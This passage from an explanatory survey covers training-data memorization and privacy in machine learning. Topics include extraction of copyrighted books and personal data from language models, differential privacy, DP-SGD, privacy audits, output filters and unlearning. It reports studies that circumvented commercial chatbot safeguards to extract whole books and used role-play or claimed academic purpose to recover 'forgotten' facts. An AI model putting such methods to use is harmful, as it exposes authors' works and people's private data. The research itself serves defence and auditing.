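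Zhang and colleagues propose methods with an error rate that a claimant can calculate. One is to plant a random canary before publication, for example by hiding a nine-digit number in the code of a web page. The claimant later ranks the *N* possible numbers, as in the exposure test, and claims membership if the real one is among the first *k*. If the model's training did not depend on the number, every candidate was equally likely to be the planted one, so

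FPR ≤ k/N.

A claimant who requires the real number to rank in the top 1% therefore has at most a 1% chance of making a false accusation. The test requires no retraining, but it works only if nobody quotes the number elsewhere. If the hospital gave Anna a random patient number and printed it in her letters, she could use the same test. A positive result would show that the model trained on something containing her number, which might be a laboratory report instead of a letter.

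The second method is a *watermark*. The author uses words from a secret random list slightly more often than usual, and a model trained on the text tends to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference is detectable even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. The third method is to extract a long passage from the model, which requires no preparation.

Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't help the author of a book already online. A test with a low false positive rate can still miss many of the works used in training. The passages planted in CroissantLLM were hard to detect even after 1,000 repetitions, so a publisher would probably have to spread canaries over many pages and combine the results.

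## What counts as extraction, and how much can be extracted, 2022 to 2026

Extracting a long passage from a model can show that the model trained on it, even if nobody planted a canary or watermark beforehand. The evidence is stronger when the output has to match the original closely and when a model that never trained on the text would rarely produce such a match. Researchers refined both criteria between 2022 and 2026. They also found that some models could reproduce almost all of a few famous books but almost nothing of most others.

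### From one answer to a probability

Most studies use a version of the exact-completion test that Carlini and colleagues ran on GPT-Neo in 2022. Researchers usually give the model 50 tokens from a training text and check whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 tokens, about 37 words of ordinary prose.

A yes-or-no result can mislead. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested LLaMA 1 13B, one of Meta's early models, on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Its output differed slightly from the book, so the test recorded a failure. But the exact text was almost as probable as that output, at 14.3% against 14.8%. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so a user who repeated the prompt would get Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

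*Probabilistic extraction*, which Hayes, Swanberg and others introduced in 2025, calculates this chance without generating any text. The researcher runs the whole passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens to get p, the chance of an exact match. The calculation usually assumes that the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so p is zero if any correct token falls outside those 40. Otherwise, p is still tiny unless every correct token has a probability close to 1. If each has a probability of 0.9, p is only 0.5%. A common cutoff for extraction, p = 0.1%, requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

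An attacker can make up for a low p by trying many times. With p = 1%, the chance of at least one exact match reaches 90% after about 229 tries. But an insurer trying to extract Anna's discharge letter would have 229 letters and no sure way to tell which one, if any, is real. The measure is more useful to the hospital, which has the letter and can compute p for every part of it before releasing the model.

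### Near-verbatim copies

*Near-verbatim* tests count a continuation as extracted if inserting, deleting or replacing a few tokens would turn it into the original, because a copy of Anna's letter with a misplaced comma still reveals her diagnosis. The probability of extraction is then the total probability of all continuations that meet this test.

A 50-token passage has too many near-verbatim versions to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two tokens gives over a trillion versions. Sampling is also slow, because reliably estimating a 0.1% probability takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues instead build continuations token by token, keep the 20 most probable at each step, and add up the probabilities of the finished ones within five edits of the original. The sum is a lower bound because it leaves out any version dropped along the way. For the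 *Gatsby* passage, it was 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact text.

They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public and includes them.

| Share of passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The share in the bottom right is more than four times the share in the top left, for the same model and text. The rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser tests weren't just counting chance resemblances.

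For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, near-verbatim matching added 1,606 overlapping passages that exact matching missed, compared with 76 for Llama 2 7B. For 1,289 of the 1,606 passages, the exact text had a probability of zero. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, possibly because the model had trained on several editions. However, five edits could change a dose or a phone number in a medical record, so a near match doesn't always reveal the important information.

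### Books in open-weight models

An average over a whole training set reveals little about any one document. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 of these books individually on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

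They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters in the book and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the remaining 50 exactly. They then measured how much of the book was covered by completions with at least a given probability.

| Share of the book covered, by minimum chance | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
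| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, LLaMA 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the 200 books gave figures as low as those for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had trained on Books3, so a model doesn't necessarily memorize a book in its training data. At a minimum chance of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*.

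The results also depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B completed about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens of preceding text, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800. Longer prompts had no such effect on books the models had not trained on, so the increase came from memorization. From those books, the researchers could extract only copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear in many other places.

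These tests take their prompts from the book itself, so they can't produce a copy for someone who doesn't already have one. But for *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole book from its first few words. The model otherwise worked only from its own output and from chapter headings that the program inserted. The result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

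### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to their models try to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models on 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. They circumvented some of the safeguards. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening, and they counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

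| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by risk, because the settings differed between models and the researchers reported their most successful runs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0%, about 3,200 words, shows how much the researchers could extract rather than how much the model had memorized.

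Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. GPT-4.1 yielded none of *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote its own version of the opening, with the same characters and similar events, which may matter for copyright but isn't extraction. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training, which is evidence that the successes came from memorization.

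The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems. The figures are for models from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Fine-tuning that revives recall

Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that the training that turned a language model into ChatGPT hid memorized text without removing it. Fine-tuning can bring such text back, even when the new data is unrelated. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, using only novels by Haruki Murakami. They tested the models on summaries of passages by 32 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a test book. Afterwards, the longest passage reproduced by any of the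 three models exceeded 460 words.

The paper's best-known figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker evidence. It counts every match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Cooper objects that five words are too few to distinguish memorization from ordinary English, and that a summary supplies names, events and phrases that a model can rearrange into a match. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories instead, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest match was 18 words. Cooper adds that the matches are scattered through other text, so nobody could assemble them into a book without already having a copy. Cooper does accept the long passages as extraction.

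A revised version of the paper gives the lengths of the matches. On books by authors other than Murakami, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words, or roughly 3% of a typical book, were in matches of 50 words or more. A few books were far more exposed. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of that length, which neither chance nor the summaries could plausibly explain.

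The revised paper also compares the test books with unrelated books and the text generated for them, as controls. These controls help rule out common phrases as the explanation for matches, but they don't show how much a model can reconstruct from a summary of the test book. To measure that, the researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

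### Models that fill in gaps

The models described so far generate text from left to right. *Diffusion language models* start with a text in which some or all tokens are missing and fill these in over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data and fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They then gave both models the text before each of 3,000 email addresses. For 213 of these addresses, the left-to-right model had at least a 50% chance of producing the address in 10,000 tries, compared with 16 addresses for the diffusion model.

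This comparison leaves out the text after the gap, which a diffusion model can use directly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) extracted up to three times as many exact passages when they revealed the beginning and end of each passage as when they revealed the same amount of text at the beginning alone. When they hid only the email addresses, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of them. A left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text, but it did better than LLaDA-8B when the attacker also used the following text to choose among its guesses. The models were trained on this data five times, so the rates would probably be lower for text that appears only once in ordinary training.

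An attacker could use redacted documents as this kind of prompt. Suppose the hospital publishes its discharge letters with the names blanked out, and also releases a diffusion model that it trained on the originals. Anyone could give the model Anna's redacted letter and prompt it to fill in the name.

### Could the model have guessed the text?

In 2025, Ken Liu and others objected that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because language models can complete texts exactly without having trained on them. In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues replied in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that the objection doesn't account for near-copies of those texts in the training data. They agree that a match alone doesn't prove memorization; a researcher must also show that the model reproduces training text more readily than comparable text it wasn't trained on.

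A model's ability to produce a text doesn't prove that it trained on that text. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence, for example, does so equally well whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Methods for measuring memorization can have the same problem. One method from 2024 counts a quotation as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. For Llama 2 13B, the search finds such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also does so for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

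They propose a *conformal test*, which makes the comparison with a known error rate:

1. Choose the passages to test, and collect N similar passages that the model cannot have trained on.
2. Score every passage in the same way, for example by the probability of its last 50 tokens given the first 50.
3. For each tested passage, count the unseen passages that score at least as high, and calculate (1 + count)/(N + 1).
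4. Call the passage memorized if the result is no higher than a false positive rate chosen in advance.

Suppose the hospital compares a passage from Anna's letter with 999 passages from letters written after training, and four of them score at least as high. Counting Anna's own passage, that is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%, so the passage counts as memorized at a false positive rate of 1%. If the model had not trained on Anna's letter, her passage would be equally likely to take any place among the 1,000, and would land in the top ten 1% of the time. This false positive rate applies to each passage separately, so a hospital that tested 10,000 unmemorized passages should expect about 100 false alarms. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized in a way that this prompt doesn't reveal.

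Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. When the model had to supply ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages, with a false positive rate of 1.84%. Predictable text could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54, or 24%). With 50 tokens, the match rate fell to 0.74% and the false positive rate to 0.04%, and the only matching passage from the later articles turned out not to be truly unseen.

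The unseen articles are newer than the training articles, the same flaw that undermined WikiMIA, so the real share of false positives at ten tokens could be higher than 24%. The difference in dates probably matters less at 50 tokens, where exact matches on unseen text are very rare.

Longer passages also give more evidence of memorization when the test uses probabilities. After subtracting a false positive rate of about 0.1%, 2.64% of training passages were above the probability threshold with 50-token endings, compared with 1.06% with ten-token endings. The model can guess many short endings without having memorized them, so the threshold for those must be very high. It can be much lower for 50-token endings because almost no unseen ending of that length has even a modest probability.

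### Memorized but out of reach

To study single books, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, such as the repeated quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, because the model could have memorized them from elsewhere. In each later book, they then found the 50-token ending to which the model gave the highest probability, and used that probability as the threshold for the earlier book. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

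By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold comes from a single comparison book, so it carries no guaranteed error rate. But the results don't depend heavily on the exact thresholds, since raising them 100,000-fold only lowered the first three figures to 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%. The 0.1% cutoff in the study of 200 books was therefore far stricter than necessary to show memorization, and that study's figures are probably too low.

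An attacker cannot realistically extract most of this memorized text by repeated prompting. If the model outputs a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of one match. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage *extractably memorized* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and an attacker can almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified under exact matching and 18.7% under near-verbatim matching.

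How much can realistically be extracted depends on what the attacker knows and controls. This experiment prompted the model with the 50 tokens that precede each passage, which an outsider may not have. But an attacker who controls how the model generates text can search for the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This recovers some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 tries.

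### Courts and regulators

Copyright courts have to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work as well as whether it can output one. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the memorized text inside a model and the extracted output can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

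Also in November 2025, the High Court in London found no copyright infringement in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, on the ground that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of copies in the model's parameters might have changed the outcome. In 2023, researchers had extracted about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the model stores none of its training data. But the extraction doesn't show that the model had memorized Getty's photographs.

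In 2025, two US judges found that training on books can be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. One case concerned Anthropic's models and the other Meta's. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

The study of 200 books supports both sides in such disputes. Cooper and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 70B could legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, in which case every download might count as distributing a copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. But they consider class actions, in which one case covers many authors, a poor fit for memorization claims because the amount memorized varies so much from book to book.

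Data protection law uses a different test, based on whether anyone could realistically obtain personal data from a model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, set out this test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Authorities assess this case by case and must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

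If users could only send prompts to the hospital's model, a passage from Anna's letter that the model generates with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would probably pose an insignificant risk. If the hospital published the parameters, it would also have to consider that attackers could search directly for probable text, fine-tune the model further, or try to reconstruct the letter from the parameters.

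## Defences and privacy audits, 2016 to 2026

Developers can't show that the risk of extraction is insignificant just by trying the known attacks, because someone may invent a better one. *Differential privacy*, defined in 2006, limits how well any attack can work, including future ones. It usually makes models less accurate, so many developers settle for a weak guarantee or rely on informal defences. Auditors test both the guarantees and the informal defences by attacking the models.

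### What differential privacy promises

Training involves random choices, so the same records can lead to many different models. A training method is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, trained on one dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, trained on the other) + δ.

With a small ε, adding Anna's record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The δ allows for rare exceptions. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend keeping δ below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published one randomly chosen patient's full record would satisfy the definition.

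Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" about Anna. The probability of S is the attack's TPR if the hospital trained with her record, and its FPR if it trained without, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same reasoning applies to the answer "non-member", which gives a second limit. With δ = 0, the two limits together imply the following:

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest accuracy in a balanced test | Highest advantage |
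|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.999 |

If an insurer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, a guarantee of ε = 1 limits it to identifying 27 of 10,000 members. At ε = 8, the limit rises to nearly all of them.

Yeom and colleagues proved a simpler limit in their Theorem 1, using a version of the definition that swaps one record for another instead of removing it. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the inequality, with δ = 0, gives

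advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR ≤ e^ε − 1.

This bound is 0.11 at ε = 0.1, about twice the best possible bound. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is uninformative because an advantage can never exceed 1. Using both limits gives the sharper bound in the table, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The guarantee holds for every record, however unusual, and for attackers who have the model's parameters or already know all the other records. But it covers one record at a time, so if Anna has five records in the data, the ε for all five together is five times as large.

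### DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues' training method, *DP-SGD*, changes ordinary stochastic gradient descent so that no record can influence the model much. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each record with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately.
3. *Clip* each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every entry, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
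5. Divide by the expected batch size and take a step in the opposite direction.
6. Update a running total of the privacy spent, and stop training when it reaches the chosen ε.

In some of the CIFAR-10 experiments, C was 3, σ was 6 and a batch held about 4,000 images. If Anna's gradient had a length of 12, clipping would shorten it to 3. Her record could then move the batch average by at most 0.00075, while the noise in each entry of the average would have a standard deviation of 0.0045. The model still learns because the gradients of thousands of records partly agree, which makes their shared direction detectable despite the noise.

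Step 6 matters because every step reveals a little more. Simply adding up the worst case of each step gives a huge total, but in reality some steps happen to make Anna's membership look more likely and others less likely. Abadi and colleagues measure this with the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability with her record and without it. For each step they bound α(λ), the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss). These bounds add up across steps, and the total gives

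δ = the smallest value of e^(total α(λ) − λε) over all λ.

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, this method gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps. The best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 for the same training, so the new method proved a stronger privacy guarantee without changing the model.

### The cost in accuracy

Abadi and colleagues' digit classifier reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without differential privacy. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 67%, 70% and 73% at ε = 2, 4 and 8, compared with about 80% without it. They had trained that classifier's lower layers on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. A hospital can similarly start from a public model, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the patients whose records the hospital uses in its own training.

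Progress since then has been slow. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 overview in which the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. The best models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much performance a language model can lose when trained with differential privacy. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and described its performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents.

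VaultGemma's guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. If one sequence contained Anna's random nine-digit patient number, an attacker without the model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, and the guarantee limits an attacker with the model to about 7.5 in a billion. If the number appeared in a dozen sequences, the combined ε would be 24, and the guarantee would no longer limit the attacker. Removing duplicates is therefore useful even when a model is trained with differential privacy.

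Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for unusual patients. In the earlier example of Feldman's memorization score, models predicted Anna's procedure correctly 95% of the time with her record and 20% without it. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, if the figure without her record stayed at 20%, the figure with it could be at most 54%. If accurate predictions for patients like her depend on her record, differential privacy makes those predictions worse. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases and that its accuracy depends heavily on settings such as the clipping limit and the batch size.

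### Turning an attack into a measurement

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the true value may be lower. An *audit* works from the other side. Rearranging the inequality for TPR gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR),

so any successful membership attack proves that ε is at least some value. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without, and the attack answers "member" for 300 of the first group and 30 of the second. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm is 2.3. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least about 1.9. If the developer claimed ε = 1, there must be a mistake in the proof or the code.

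Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that ordinary attacks gave very low lower bounds on privacy loss, partly because clipping weakens the effect of planted records. They therefore designed records that shift the model in the direction in which the training data varies least, where even a small shift is noticeable. Their bounds were about ten times as high as those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper limits.

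The number of trials also limits what an audit can show. With 500 trials and 99% confidence, Jagielski and colleagues could not have proved an ε above 4.54 even with an attack that never failed.

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song et al., 2021) compared six attackers with increasing powers. The weakest could only query the finished model about a random record. On a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 4, this attacker had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. Much of the difference between 0.31 and 4 comes from the small number of successes. The raw rates would give 2.1, but they are based on about 17 hits and two false alarms in 1,000 trials.

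The strongest attacker chose the whole dataset, inserted its own gradients and saw the model after every training step. The lower bound on ε from this attack matched the proven upper bound, so proving a smaller ε for DP-SGD requires assuming a weaker attacker.

### Why some auditors get tighter bounds

Work on auditing often uses "white-box" for an auditor who sees every intermediate version of the model, and sometimes for one who can also insert gradients. Either auditor has much more access than one who sees only the finished parameters. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker with these powers, so an auditor who has them can come closest to the proven limit.

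Suppose the auditor plants a record whose gradient always has length C and always points in one direction, to which no other record contributes. With the settings that give ε = 1.26, the record appears in about 100 of the 10,000 batches and adds 100C in that direction, while the noise over all the steps has a standard deviation of 400C. The auditor can add up the updates in that direction and see the shift directly. Someone who sees only the final loss on a planted image must detect the record's effect after thousands of further updates have changed how the network responds to the image.

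Nasr and colleagues found that attackers with access to only the final model did almost as well as those with access to every version. Access to the intermediate versions may therefore matter less than the ability to insert gradients.

Auditors with less access have since narrowed the gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the model's starting parameters to make a canary as easy to detect as possible. The privacy proof still applies because it holds for any starting parameters. With a proven ε of 10 and 1,000 training records, they measured an ε of at least 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, the figures were 6.48 and 4.96. The method requires control over the starting parameters, which a hospital auditing its own training has but an insurer auditing the hospital does not. The results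 show that earlier black-box audits produced low bounds at least partly because their attacks were weak.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training hundreds of models is too expensive for large networks. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many models with many canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and guesses the results of the coin flips, skipping any canaries that are too uncertain. Ignoring δ, each guess is right with a probability of at most

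e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

If a coin flip decides whether each canary enters the training data, an auditor of a model trained with ε = 1 can expect to guess at most 73% of the flips correctly. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the simplest formula in Steinke and colleagues' paper rules out any ε below about 1.25 with 95% confidence. The hard part was proving that canaries in the same model can count almost like separate experiments, which they did using the independence of the coin flips.

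On a CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 4, the audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 with white-box access, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method's bound stays below the true ε whatever settings the auditor chooses, even in the simple case of adding Gaussian noise to a number. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) instead uses the known form of DP-SGD's noise to get tight estimates from a few runs, and recommends such audits as a routine check for programming errors.

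Researchers have continued to reduce the computation that audits require. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) addresses the harder black-box case, in which the auditor can plant records but cannot change the training procedure. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes an improved single-run audit, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) develops one that needs no new training.

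Modi and colleagues showed in August 2026 how much an audit's result depends on its canaries. Their version of DP-SGD repeatedly scores the records by how unusual they are under the current model and leaves out the most unusual ones. The proven ε stays the same because a record's score depends on the other records only through the model, which is already private. In tests where the canaries were planted images and the auditor had access to only the final model, the measured ε fell to about zero, with almost no loss of accuracy.

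Typical canaries are mislabelled or strange images, which such a filter is well suited to remove. Modi and colleagues also tried canaries designed to get past it, and the measured ε was still lower than for ordinary DP-SGD. They acknowledge that either the method is more private than theory can prove or current audits miss some leakage. The filter could also remove the records of real patients with rare conditions. Modi and colleagues found only mild harm to minority groups if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records, which offers little reassurance to a hospital with only one patient of a certain kind.

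### Informal defences and the most exposed records

Many developers rely on defences that have no proven privacy guarantee. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, for example, stronger regularization made the membership inference attack LiRA much less successful and often improved the model's accuracy. They note that differential privacy with an ε of 1 or less makes membership inference unreliable, but that lower accuracy and extra computation discourage developers from using it.

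Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that averages can hide a defence's failure on the most vulnerable records. They re-examined five informal defences, using stronger attacks adapted to each one and measuring leakage for those records. The original evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though it used so little noise that its proven ε was too large to be a useful guarantee.

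DP-SGD can protect records even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. Clipping and noise still limit the influence of every record, including the outliers, and an attack may need far more influence than that to succeed. However, the protection that Aerni and colleagues measured for DP-SGD is empirical, like that of the other defences, and a stronger attack could reduce it.

When hospitals train a model together through federated learning, secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. To protect both the updates and the finished model, the hospitals would need to combine it with a defence such as DP-SGD.

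### Output filters

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check the output before users see it. The simplest filter for a language model compares each new stretch of text with an index of the training data and blocks exact copies. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that stopped all exact copying, but the model still leaked training data in slightly altered form. Users could get around the filter by asking for a small change of style, and sometimes by using the original prompt unchanged.

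A filter that also blocks near-copies would catch more of these, but it would block more harmless text too. It would still miss a summary of Anna's letter that includes her diagnosis. Like the fixes for image generators, it can't protect a published model.

Filtering a classifier's output has similar limits. Shokri and colleagues' attack still did far better than guessing when their hospital model returned only the most likely procedure.

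### Unlearning

If Anna asks the hospital to remove her data, it can delete her record and retrain the model. *Unlearning* methods are meant to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the existing model. Some raise the loss on the unwanted data, some train the model to give other answers, and others disrupt its internal representation of the unwanted topic.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) warned in *Position* that the usual tests of unlearning are too optimistic. In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested how easily users could recover supposedly forgotten information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then applied four methods to make it forget two of them. Three methods scored over 0.91 out of 1 on a standard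 measure of how closely the model resembled one never trained on those two authors, and the fourth scored 0.77.

A second language model then wrote and revised prompts to extract the answers, for example by claiming an academic purpose or asking the model to play a role. A third model judged that 72.8% to 84.3% of the replies revealed the answer, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Microsoft Research's November announcement of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), reports that information can look forgotten and still be recoverable.

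These percentages probably overstate how much the model remembered. The judge counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 out of 1. A human checked ten replies and disagreed with the judge on three, two of which were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. Some answers were also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Gupta and colleagues do not report attacking a model that had never trained on data about the authors, a test that would have shown how many "leaks" came from guessing.

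Other replies are much harder to explain that way. One model reproduced a whole sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and another named the literary prize an author had won. The four methods clearly left some of the information in the model, though the study can't show how much.

Simply asking the model to answer from its training data, without an elaborate prompt, produced leak rates of 77.5% to 82.5%. *Leak@k* found that repeating a question can also recover information. Almost all the unlearning methods it tested seemed to work when the model always chose the most likely token, but the information came back when the model sampled its answers, as chatbots normally do.

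An attacker with access to a model's parameters can recover more of the knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes an Anthropic study of 23 models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous hacking knowledge. Some did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, but 14 of the 23 still gave the full text of the correct answer a higher probability than the other options on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers.

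Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment also described by 新智元, researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other deleted facts, which could not be inferred from the first set.

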